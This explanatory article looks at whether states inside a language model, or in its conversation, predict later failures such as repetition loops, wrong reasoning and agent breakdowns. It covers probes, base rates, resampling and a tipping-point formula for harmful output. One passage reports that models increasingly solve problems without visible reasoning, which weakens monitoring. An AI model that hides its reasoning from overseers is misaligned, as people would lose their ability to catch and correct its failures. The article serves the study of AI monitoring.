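# Leading indicators versus deterministic precursors of language model failures

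## What is a warning state, and what is it supposed to predict?

A warning state is a condition of a language model, or of its conversation, that researchers take as a sign of a later failure. A fixed rule has to identify the state at a given moment, such as when a score computed from the numbers inside the model passes a threshold while the model is still answering. Several research groups have proposed such states as early warnings, so that a person or a program can step in before the failure does harm. They may claim that a state is a leading indicator, which makes a later failure more likely but not certain, or make the stronger claim that it is a deterministic precursor, after which failure always follows unless someone intervenes. Judging either claim requires knowing how a model produces text, what counts as a failure, and when the failure begins.

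### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over thousands of other tokens. The answer will then be Sydney three times in ten, even with the same model and the same question.

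Temperature and top-p sampling adjust the draw. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1, so values of *T* below 1 favour the likelier tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes for their combined probability to reach a set threshold. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, a study of repetition loops. With those settings, Canberra would come up about 73% of the time and Sydney 27%.

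Before drawing each token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. For every token in the text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's list to compute the probabilities for the next token. Apart from rounding differences, the same text in the same model gives the same activations and probabilities, so only the draw is random.

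Nobody can see a coming failure in several thousand numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that condenses them into one score. The usual form is

*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on many prompts, save *h* each time, record what the model went on to do, and adjust *w* and *b* until high scores go with the outcome of interest. On new text the probe needs only *h*.

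Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained a probe to predict which option Llama 3.1 8B would choose on multiple-choice questions, such as whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit or resorb bone. The model writes a short explanation before naming its option, but the probe used only *h* from the 18th layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any text. The probe did better than guessing on all eight of their multiple-choice datasets, and fewer than a thousand training examples were often enough. Activations can therefore carry information about text the model has not yet written, and every proposal for an internal early warning relies on this.

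### What counts as a failure, and when it begins

Wrong answers are hard to predict, even though they are the simplest failure to describe. Ashok and May could often predict that the model would decline to answer or break a required output format, but not that it would pick the wrong option. They attribute this to knowledge that the model itself lacks.

It is also unclear where a wrong answer starts. Researchers use "onset" for the first token, step or turn at which a failure is present. Suppose a model makes an error in the second line of a six-line calculation and states a wrong total in the sixth. The onset is line six if only the answer counts, but line two if the reasoning counts too. An alarm in line four is therefore a warning under the first definition but not under the second.

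A repetition loop takes up more text, because the model keeps repeating a phrase or pattern until the response hits a length limit. De Negri and colleagues set that limit at 4,096 tokens and counted a response as failed only if the loop lasted to the end. They placed the onset at the first token of the first cycle, before a reader could see any repetition. Some repetition is sound, such as a search that works through "N = 41", "N = 42" and so on, as long as each line checks a new case. Their definition also counts a response as sound if it loops for a while and then ends normally, though this is a convention that another researcher might well change.

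The longest of these failures occur in agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attempts at the same telephone-support task, restoring picture messages on a customer's phone. Both runs start with the same diagnosis and mobile data top-up. One agent then checks the network mode, moves the phone from 2G to a faster network and restores the service. The other calls an unavailable tool, repeats repairs, leaves the phone on 2G and hands the case over unsolved at step 20.

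It would be odd to say that the second run was already failing at step 1, since the successful run began the same way. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate websites, places the onset of failure at the first critical error that the agent never corrects. A wrong click that the agent undoes two steps later does not count. The rule is sensible, but one can apply it only after the run ends, because until then a later step might repair the error. It is also inexact. The study used a language model to mark the onsets, and in a comparison on 150 runs, the model's choice was within one step of the human label 80% of the time.

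### Horizons, base rates and alarms

A prediction of failure also needs a horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches. Huang and colleagues trained monitors for several horizons, including the next three steps and the rest of the run. The unsolved phone case ended at step 20. At step 13, a prediction that the run would end in failure within three steps would be wrong, but a prediction that it would eventually end in failure would be right. By step 17, both would be right. Monitors with different horizons therefore make different predictions, and one with a long horizon may look wrong for a while before it turns out right. The horizon also doesn't guarantee a particular amount of notice, because a monitor that looks three steps ahead may raise its alarm only at the last step.

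A prediction should be judged against the base rate, which is how often the failure occurs over the same horizon in all cases, whether or not a warning preceded it. In the main human-checked test set of De Negri and colleagues, loops occurred in 3.2% of responses from Apertus, 7.8% from Llama and 8.6% from Mistral, three open models of similar size. If 8% of responses looped after a warning state, that would be two and a half times the base rate for Apertus but slightly below the base rate for Mistral. The base rate also varies by task. On programming and medical questions kept out of training, the same three models looped in only 0.2% to 1.1% of responses.

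Adding a threshold to a probe's score turns it into a monitor that raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts sound work more often. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a failure in which the monitor raises an alarm. If 200 agent runs succeed and the monitor raises an alarm during 20 of them, the rate is 10%, the level Huang and colleagues aimed for when they set their thresholds. Calculating the share of alarms that are false would also require knowing how many failing runs raised an alarm.

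De Negri and colleagues used one set of responses to choose each threshold, taking the lowest value at which no more than 5% of sound responses raised an alarm. They then applied it unchanged to a new set. They count false alarms by response, so a sound response of 2,000 tokens counts as a false alarm if even one token is above the threshold. This standard is strict, and it is fair if every alarm stops the model.

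Instead of choosing a threshold, many papers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two failing responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failing response scores higher in five of the six pairs of a failing and a sound response, all but the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) reports values between 0.66 and 0.74 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a score meant to pick out wrong solutions. This means the wrong solution gets the higher score in roughly seven out of ten pairs of a wrong and a correct solution.

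### Judging, detecting and warning

An AUROC computed from one score per finished response doesn't show when the score rose. The timing matters because people want monitors for three different jobs, which De Negri and colleagues distinguish as response classification, failure detection and early warning.

Consider a response that enters a loop at token 1,000 and runs on to the limit of 4,096. A monitor that raises its alarm at the last token has classified the response. A user can then discard the text and try again, but the model has already generated all 4,096 tokens. A monitor that raises its alarm at token 1,200 has detected the loop in progress, and stopping there saves almost 2,900 tokens. Only an alarm before token 1,000 is an early warning, because it leaves time to stop or redirect the model before the loop begins. De Negri and colleagues give particular attention to the 256 tokens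 just before the onset, so an alarm at token 850 would fall inside their warning window. An AUROC computed from each response's highest score does not distinguish these three cases if that score is the same in all of them.

The distinction can be hard to apply to agents. In the unsolved phone case, Huang and colleagues' monitor first raised an alarm at step 13, seven steps before the run ended. That is useful notice if the failure is dated to the final verdict. Pan and colleagues would date it to the first error that the agent never corrected, which may have come before the alarm. In that case, the monitor detected the failure rather than predicting it. An operator could still make good use of those seven steps, but a claim that some state precedes failure needs to be measured from that first uncorrected error.

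### Why look inside the model

Warnings are useful because people otherwise learn whether an agent's run succeeded only when it is over. By then, as Huang and colleagues point out, early errors may have spread through later steps. If the agent has access to real systems, the result can be much worse than a wasted run. The *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, and it lists plain mistakes among the things to catch.

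An obvious place to look for early signs is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gave a good argument for looking there, which was that models could not complete some hard tasks without putting their steps into words. That argument has since lost some of its force. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

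In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Someone reading the transcript would have seen none of the steps. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is now looking into alternatives to visible reasoning, including activation monitoring. This is a reason to examine activations, but only experiments on particular failures can settle whether they give usable early warnings.

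Many published warning states are based on evidence other than activations. The monitors that De Negri and colleagues compare draw on the length of the response, the words in it, the model's confidence in those words, and its activations. Huang and colleagues use the log of an agent's actions and their results. The score in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* is computed from next-token probabilities, which are the model's output. Pendyala's *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers* infers risk states from the text of conversations, counts its horizons in turns, and describes the signal as a proxy for the model's internal state.

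Strictly speaking, a warning state is internal only if it is read from the model's activations. One inferred from text may be just as useful, and it also works with commercial models whose developers give outsiders no access to the layers, which is the situation Pan and colleagues designed their monitor for. But a rule based only on the conversation may be detecting a hard task or a confused user, so its success would not show that anything inside the model predicts the failure.

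## What separates a leading indicator from a deterministic precursor?

Whether researchers read a warning state from activations or from text, their claim about it comes down to two probabilities. Let W stand for the appearance of the warning state, and F for a failure that begins after it and within the horizon, with nobody intervening. P(F | W) is the conditional failure probability, meaning the probability of F in cases where W has appeared. P(F | not W) is the probability of F in cases where it has not. A deterministic precursor requires

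P(F | W) = 1,

while a leading indicator requires only

P(F | W) > P(F | not W).

Suppose the state appears in 200 of 1,000 agent runs, and 60 of those 200 fail, as do 20 of the other 800. Then P(F | W) is 0.3 and P(F | not W) is 0.025. The base rate is 80 in 1,000, or 0.08. It always lies between the two probabilities because it is their weighted average, so comparing P(F | W) with the base rate leads to the same conclusion as comparing it with P(F | not W). Runs with the state are twelve times as likely to fail as runs without it, but 70% of runs with the state still succeed.

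The inequality is easy to satisfy, since 0.081 against 0.080 would also pass. Calling a state a leading indicator therefore conveys very little without the two numbers.

### Sufficient and necessary states

A state is sufficient for failure if failure always follows it, and necessary if failure never occurs without it. A deterministic precursor must be sufficient but need not be necessary. In each row of the table below, 80 of 1,000 runs fail, and the four counts show how many runs failed and how many didn't, with and without a warning.

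| The state is | Warned, failed | Warned, sound | Unwarned, failed | Unwarned, sound | P(F given W) | P(F given not W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient and necessary | 80 | 0 | 0 | 920 | 1 | 0 |
| sufficient only | 20 | 0 | 60 | 920 | 1 | 0.061 |
| necessary only | 80 | 120 | 0 | 800 | 0.40 | 0 |
| neither | 60 | 140 | 20 | 780 | 0.30 | 0.025 |

A state can be sufficient for failure without being necessary. If an agent may take at most 20 steps, has used 18 and still needs four to finish, it will fail whatever it does next, but other agents fail with plenty of steps left. Opening a confidential file is necessary for leaking its contents but not sufficient, since most agents that open such a file leak nothing.

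A deterministic precursor is not always the better alarm. In the table, the state that is sufficient but not necessary never raises a false alarm, but it misses 60 of the 80 failures. The state that is neither sufficient nor necessary catches 60 of the 80 but raises 140 false alarms. An operator might well prefer the second state if each alarm only requires a quick look from a person. Huang and colleagues made a similar choice when they set thresholds that tolerate some false alarms.

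### Where the uncertainty comes from

How a language model picks each token determines whether a complete description of its state is enough to predict with certainty whether it will fail.

With sampling, the complete state fixes only the probabilities of the next token. If the program samples at an ordinary temperature without excluding unlikely tokens, every token in the vocabulary has a nonzero probability. Any continuation is then possible, so P(F | W) can equal 1 only if every possible continuation counts as a failure. A small chance of escaping a failure at each token can also become a large chance over many tokens. A model with a 1% chance of leaving a repetition loop at each token has an 87% chance of leaving it within 200 tokens, because 0.99 to the power 200 is about 0.13.

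A top-p cut-off can make a loop inescapable. De Negri and colleagues set top-p to 0.9. At that setting, if the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.95 after the temperature adjustment, it reaches the threshold alone and is the only token left to draw. If this happens at every step, the loop cannot end before the length limit, even though the program is set to sample.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw because the program always takes the most probable token. With exact arithmetic, the complete state then fixes the whole text. Real computers round their results, however, and a small difference in rounding can decide between two nearly tied tokens. In principle, the complete state would predict any failure perfectly, but the obvious way to get that prediction is to run the model to the end.

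Researchers instead use a probe, whose score depends only on the weighted sum *w* · *h* and so discards almost all the information in the state. With weights of (1, 1), activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a sum of 4 and therefore the same score, although one may lead to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. With several thousand numbers in *h*, very many different states share each score.

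Under greedy decoding, a conditional failure probability of 0.7 therefore means that 70% of the cases with this score were bound to fail and the other 30% were bound to succeed. Under sampling, it could also mean that each case had a 70% chance of failing. Restarting the model many times from the same partial text can distinguish these possibilities, but running each prompt once cannot.

Conversations and agent runs add chance events from outside the model. A user may correct the model's mistake or introduce a new one, and a tool that was unavailable at step 10 may work at step 12. The activations at the time of the alarm don't contain this information. A deterministic claim about an agent would have to hold for every reply that its users and tools might give, and a score read at one layer is unlikely to support such a broad claim.

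### One success against fifty failures

One successful run in which W occurred refutes the claim that W is a deterministic precursor, however many other runs with W failed. This holds only if the researchers fixed the rule for W beforehand, labelled the outcome correctly and did not intervene in the run. They can narrow the rule to exclude the exception, but they must then test the new rule on a new set of runs.

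Confirmation is much harder. Suppose 50 warned runs all fail. If the true conditional failure probability is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is *p* to the power 50. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.94.

So a state after which 6% of runs succeed would produce this perfect record about once in 22 attempts. Raising the lower bound to 0.99 takes 299 failures without a success, and raising it to 0.999 takes 2,995. No finite number of failures raises it to 1.

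The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the cases the claim is about. Fifty continuations of one prompt give a bound for that prompt only. A research group that wants to say "always" needs an argument from how the model works, like the one for the agent that has too few steps left. Runs can then test whether the argument applies.

### How seismologists and nuclear regulators define a precursor

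Seismologists have long had to choose between making a probabilistic claim and a deterministic one. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), the report of an international commission that the Italian government appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, defines a prediction as a deterministic statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a given region, period and range of magnitudes. It defines a forecast as a statement that gives such an earthquake a probability greater than zero and less than one.

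The commission calls a change "diagnostic" if it can predict the location, time and magnitude of a coming earthquake with high probability and low error rates. This is a little weaker than P(F | W) = 1 because it requires only a high probability, but it is also stricter because earthquakes that arrive without an alarm count as errors. A diagnostic precursor must therefore be nearly sufficient and nearly necessary, close to the first row of the table.

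Nobody has found a diagnostic precursor of large earthquakes. Researchers have looked at many candidates, including radon in groundwater, the speed of seismic waves, electrical signals and animal behaviour. By 1994 an international panel had examined 40 nominated precursors. It rejected 31, could not decide on four, and put five on a preliminary list, two of which were based on a single instance each. According to the commission, later reviews found that none of the published candidates were diagnostic. In a more recent report on the views of forecasting experts, Mizrahi writes that current models still fail to forecast large earthquakes with high probability.

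Forecasts can still carry a good deal of information. In the commission's example, the long-term record gives a 0.01% chance of a large earthquake in a small area and period, and a burst of small tremors raises it to 1%. The ratio of the two, which the commission calls the probability gain, is 100. The tremors are an excellent leading indicator, even though no large earthquake follows them 99% of the time.

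Seismologists can call a tremor a foreshock only after a larger earthquake follows it, because at the time it looks like any other tremor. An agent's first uncorrected error can also be identified only in hindsight, since the agent might still correct it, so neither label can define a warning state.

Nuclear regulators use "precursor" for something far weaker than seismologists' diagnostic signals. In its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission classifies events at power plants by how likely they made core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel). If equipment was out of service, the staff calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage during that period. The condition is a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million.

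For an event that disturbs the plant directly, such as the loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event. The threshold is again one in a million, or higher for plants where certain standard faults already carry more risk than that. An event at the one-in-a-million threshold would almost always end without core damage. A "significant" precursor has a probability, or an increase in probability, of at least one in a thousand. In a summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 149 precursors in one decade and dates the last significant one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant.

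In this usage, a precursor is a leading indicator with an estimated probability that the failure will follow. The regulator has to get that probability from a risk model of the plant, because core damage is too rare for anyone to count how often it follows a given fault. Researchers who study language models can rerun the model as many times as their budget allows and count how often the failure follows. But the word "precursor" in a paper's title does not show which of these claims the paper makes.

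### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have made the stronger claim of a deterministic precursor. Their *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) derives what they call an exact formula for when a model's output turns from good to bad. Johnson told FirstPrinciples that this tipping point is "determined from the very start" and "hard-wired" by the prompt and the model's training. If so, anyone with access to the activations could predict the failure before the model generated any output.

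Johnson and Huo's fuller account, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, October 2026), traces the tipping to a single attention head. An attention head combines information from earlier tokens, giving most weight to those that best match the current one. It measures a match by the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A large dot product means, roughly, that the lists point in a similar direction.

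Let A be the list of numbers for the prompt, B the list for desirable content and D the list for undesirable content. For a question about the shape of the Earth, B might represent "round" and D "flat". The head initially has only the prompt as input. If A · D is larger than A · B, the prompt matches the undesirable content better, and the output is undesirable from the start.

If A · B is larger, the model begins with desirable content. Each desirable phrase then joins the text, and the head's combined list moves closer to B. This sounds reassuring, but B may match D better than it matches itself, since the dot product also grows with the size of the numbers. In that case every good phrase pulls the output a little further towards the bad. The output tips once these pulls outweigh the prompt's initial preference, which happens after

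*n* = (A · B − A · D) e^(A · B) / [(B · D − B · B) e^(B · B)]

desirable phrases, rounded up. The exponentials are the weights that the head gives to the prompt and to each desirable phrase. (The full formula also divides the exponents by a constant.) If B matches itself better than it matches D, a model that has started well never tips.

The paper illustrates this with lists of only two numbers. If the constant is left out, each desirable phrase adds a pull of about 0.15 towards D. A conversation that starts with a pull of 0.51 towards B therefore tips to D after four phrases, and one that starts with a pull of 0.02 tips after one. The conversations differ only in material added along the way, which points away from D in the first and towards it in the second.

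The result is deterministic for this simplified head when the more likely output is always chosen. A real model has many heads in many layers, as well as other components, so Johnson and Huo apply the formula by treating the whole network as one effective head. They estimate B and D by averaging activations from the second-to-last layer over six sample phrases for each.

They tested a February 2026 version on six models with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's OPT families. The three test prompts asked whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. All the tests used greedy decoding. The formula correctly distinguished immediate from delayed tipping in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 13 for always answering "immediate".

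The published paper covers seven models and reports 19 correct cases out of 21, according to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives the score as 18 of 19. Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) includes both figures, and the smaller total excludes two cases close to the boundary between outcomes. Its seventh model is Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters.

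These scores are weaker evidence for the formula than they look. By the definitions in the February version, the formula predicts an immediate tip if the text matches D at least as well as B after one generated token. The token-level measure of what happened records an immediate tip under the same condition, so the two must agree on the 13 immediate cases. Only the other five cases test the formula, and it would have got three of them right.

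As a more independent check, Johnson and Huo had Claude, Anthropic's language model, label each of 704 sentences the models had written as good or bad. People who labelled them by hand agreed every time. The labels matched the calculation from activations in 16 of 18 cases. In the other two, which both involved negation, the activations matched undesirable content but every sentence was acceptable. For example, "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the false statement "The Earth is flat".

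Those two cases refute a deterministic claim, because the state was present and decoding was greedy, yet the failure did not occur. The formula may still be a useful indicator, but 18 cases built from three prompts are too few to estimate how useful it is.

Wei Xing, who lectures on AI at the University of Sheffield and was not involved in the study, raises broader objections in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. He says the study reduces a huge system to one tiny component, which he compares to explaining a car by studying a spark plug. He adds that the study's simplified model cannot represent safety training, that the tests covered only old and basic models, and that the results do not significantly support the conclusions.

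Johnson replies that the models have the same mechanical blueprint as the leading systems, and that some were fairly large, with billions of parameters. Of the seven models in the main test, only Pythia-12B is that large. Johnson and Huo partly answer the spark-plug objection with a test of a complete transformer layer, which has ten heads and the other usual components. They passed simplified inputs through it using 50 different sets of random weights, and the output tipped every time, after 5.1 steps on average, compared with four for the bare head. The extra components therefore don't necessarily destroy the effect, though a test with random weights can't show how training changes it. A later derivation, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), covers several layers but still assumes one effective head in each.

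The two sides disagree less about safety training than they seem to. Johnson and Huo accept that it can move B and D far enough apart to prevent tipping for a particular pair of good and bad answers, but argue that a new subject or a hostile prompt can bring the risk back. This is plausible, but checking it requires running the same timing test on models trained as assistants, and none of the seven models was trained that way.

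The deterministic claim is even weaker in ordinary use, because chatbots normally sample their output. Johnson and Huo write that, at higher temperatures, the output sporadically moves between good and bad content. They also cite a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each. Of the 1,200 responses, 53% contained harmful content, and repeating the same prompt could give different outcomes.

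Their largest body of evidence from real conversations is probabilistic and covers 207,443 chatbot turns in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds that a chatbot turn contained undesirable content were 2.7 times as high when the user's previous turn also did, after adjustment for other factors. That would raise a 10% chance to about 23%. This is good evidence of a leading indicator in these conversations, but the researchers found it in labelled text and did not measure activations.

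## Once a warning state appears, can the model still succeed?

A single run shows only one of the ways a response could have ended. To estimate how likely the other endings were, researchers use a method called resampling. They cut the response off at a chosen point, have the model continue from there many times with the same sampling settings, and count how many continuations fail. If 14 of 20 fail, the estimated conditional failure probability is 0.7.

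Resampling depends on random draws. Under greedy decoding, all 20 continuations would be the same, so researchers who study a greedy response have to turn sampling on for the continuations. They then measure a slightly different system from the one that produced the response.

The standard error shows how far such an estimate typically lies from the true value. For a true failure probability *p* and *n* continuations it is

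√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the standard error is about 0.10, so a second batch of 20 could easily give 0.6 or 0.8. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this rule on two questions by splitting 1,000 continuations per position into equal groups and comparing them. The disagreement between groups scaled as group size to the power −0.49, close to the −0.5 the formula implies.

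The formula doesn't work when every continuation fails, because it then gives an error of zero. The lower bound used earlier for 50 failed runs works better in this case. If 20 out of 20 continuations fail, we can conclude only that the true probability of failure is probably above 0.86.

A resampling estimate applies to one exact partial text, while P(F | W) is an average over all the texts in which the warning state appears, which can number in the thousands. If resampling shows that some of these texts always lead to failure and the rest rarely do, a narrower rule might pick out the ones that fail.

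### Avoidable errors and repairable errors

The six-line calculation has an error in its second line. If researchers cut it after line one and some continuations reach the right total, the error was avoidable, because the first line didn't force it. If they cut it after line two and some continuations still reach the right total, the error was repairable, because the model succeeded with the mistake in its text. Researchers call both kinds of failure "recoverable", which makes the two tests easy to confuse.

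A test of whether the model can still succeed after a warning state appears should restart the model from the token where the state appears. If the state appears only after the model has made an error, restarting from before the error can't show whether failure was certain once the state appeared.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, collected solutions to competition mathematics problems from a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) and split them into segments at blank lines. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labeled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning fell in the first 30% of the response. Zhu and colleagues restarted the failed responses only from the last valid segment, before the error. In more than 20% of these responses, at least one continuation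 reached the correct answer.

So at least a fifth of these failures were avoidable. The experiment can't show how many were repairable, partly because it defines an invalid segment as one that introduces a mistake that prevents the correct answer, so failure after such a segment is certain by definition.

The 20% depends on how many continuations the researchers drew, so it is not a success probability either. If each continuation has a 5% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 19% of the time, and at least one of sixteen will succeed 56% of the time. The figure also depends on the task. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which restarts runs during training, the share of failed runs with at least one successful branch ranges from 5.0% in web shopping to 42.7% in mathematics.

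Resampling only from failed responses overestimates how often the model fails after a warning state. Suppose half of all texts with a warning state fail 90% of the time and the other half fail 50% of the time, so that P(F | W) is 0.7. Texts of the first kind are over-represented among the failed responses, so resampling only from those would give an estimate of about 0.76.

### What happens after a wrong commitment

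Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, ran both tests. They looked for the earliest segment in which a model commits to a wrong assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification that restricts everything after it. In one geometry problem, the model assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle. The researchers collected 6,000 responses from four models, with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, to 1,500 hard mathematics problems. Another language model, given the correct answers, located the wrong commitments, and human checkers agreed with it in 93 of 100 sampled cases.

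Among 484 wrong answers, 89% contained a "thinking trap", a wrong commitment that later checking failed to undo. This figure doesn't measure how often traps end in failure, which we would need to know to call them deterministic precursors.

Chen and colleagues measure this with an escape probability, the share of continuations that reach the correct answer after the wrong commitment. They drew 36 continuations per response at temperature 0.7. Most continuations started where the model had begun to doubt the commitment, check it or try another method, which gave it a good chance of recovering. They compared these with continuations from before the commitment and from random positions. The table gives the share of continuations that succeeded.

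| Model size (parameters) | Cut before the commitment | Cut after it, at a self-check | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

These models failed about 90% to 93% of the time after a wrong commitment, so the commitment did not guarantee failure. Removing it helped less than one might expect, since most continuations still failed. One reason may be that some cuts meant to fall before the commitment probably left it in the text. A trained model had to predict where the commitment was, and in a separate test it picked the exact segment only 29% of the time.

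Traps in the first fifth of a response had escape rates of 16% to 20%, compared with 10% to 11% for traps in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has more text left in which to notice an early mistake.

Their counts also show that many responses recovered without a restart. The final dataset includes 200 problems that three of the four models solved. Each model answered each problem once, so at most 200 of those answers could be wrong. But 313 of the responses contained a wrong commitment, so at least 113 of those 313 (36%) still ended with the correct answer. These were the easiest problems in the set, so the rate on harder ones may well be lower.

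The true number of escapes could be even higher. Chen and colleagues excluded 406 responses from their final dataset that reached the correct answer even though the labelling model had found a wrong commitment and no correction. They treated these as labelling errors, and many probably were, but any genuine escapes among them would count against determinism.

Agents can sometimes recover too. *SecondChance* (2026) tests repair by restarting agents from 129 checkpoints that come after an error. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% when given a repair plan.

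An agent can finish a task without fully recovering from an error. In AppWorld, one of the benchmark's simulated environments, 40 of the 84 continuations that succeeded at the task left the original error in place. If an agent books the right flight but leaves a mistaken duplicate booking on the account, an automatic check of the flight alone would pass, but the customer would not be satisfied. The probability of failure after an error therefore depends on whether finishing the task without correcting the error counts as failure.

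*When to Intervene?* (2026) follows agents without restarting them. In 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, and still completed 20.6% when they recovered from none. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recovery, because easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely.

### How suddenly the odds change

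Sampling continuations from many points in a response shows how its chance of success changes. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed answers by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. They cut each answer at ten equally spaced points and drew 16 continuations from each point. In the examples they show, the success rate was high at early cuts, dropped sharply and then stayed low. Because the cuts fall on both sides of the drop, the experiment covers both avoiding an error and repairing one, but it doesn't locate the error exactly.

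Bigelow and colleagues measured such drops much more finely. They had two 8-billion-parameter models each answer 100 multiple-choice questions once, using greedy decoding. They then resampled one model's answers at every token and the other's, which were longer, at every sentence. At each position they drew 200 continuations for every next token with a probability of at least 5%, and recorded how often each final answer came up.

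Bigelow and colleagues found that the shares of the different answers hardly changed over long stretches and then jumped, sometimes after a single token. They call the places where this happens forking points. They recorded which answer the model reached, not whether it was right, so they tested neither avoidability nor repair. But where a fork leads from a right answer to a wrong one, both tests would give very different results before and after the fork.

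Forks limit what any early warning can achieve. Suppose a model is about to draw one of two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.7 and leads to failure 5% of the time, while the second has a probability of 0.3 and leads to failure 95% of the time. Before the draw, the failure probability is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32.

At that point, even a perfect monitor could report at most a 0.32 probability of failure, because the program hasn't yet drawn the token that decides the outcome. One token later, it could report 0.95. So even a monitor that reads everything inside the model may be unable to predict failure with near certainty until that token is drawn.

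Agents seem to reach the decisive step early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) resamples 47 runs of 40 to 100 steps in which agents tried to fix software. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, and within the first five steps in four runs. The paper also lists a "certified point of no return", but sampling cannot prove that success is impossible, since 32 failures in a row would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 9%. The paper also fits a monotone curve to the results, so the fit cannot show a run's chance of success falling and later recovering.

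### Losing and regaining the correct answer

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) looked for that pattern in sixteen models answering questions from four sets of school mathematics and science problems. Every 16 tokens, they sampled 16 continuations and recorded the most common final answer. Because the sampling points are fixed, some fall before an error and others after it.

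In a "rescue", the correct answer is not the most common one at the start but is by the end, and the model gives it. In a "detour success", the correct answer is the most common at the start, loses that lead and then regains it. The other two patterns are failures. In a "failed rescue", the correct answer takes the lead for a while and then loses it. In an "escape", it leads at the start but not at the end, though Chen and colleagues use the word to mean the reverse. Models with similar accuracy could show quite different mixtures of these patterns.

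Rescues and detours show that a response can still succeed after most of its continuations are wrong, but some of these cases are probably sampling noise. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.55 throughout the response and a single wrong answer has the other 0.45. With 16 continuations per cut, the wrong answer would appear to lead at about a quarter of the cuts. Consistent with this, when Bigelow and colleagues drew up to 1,000 continuations per position, most of the small fluctuations disappeared and only the forks remained.

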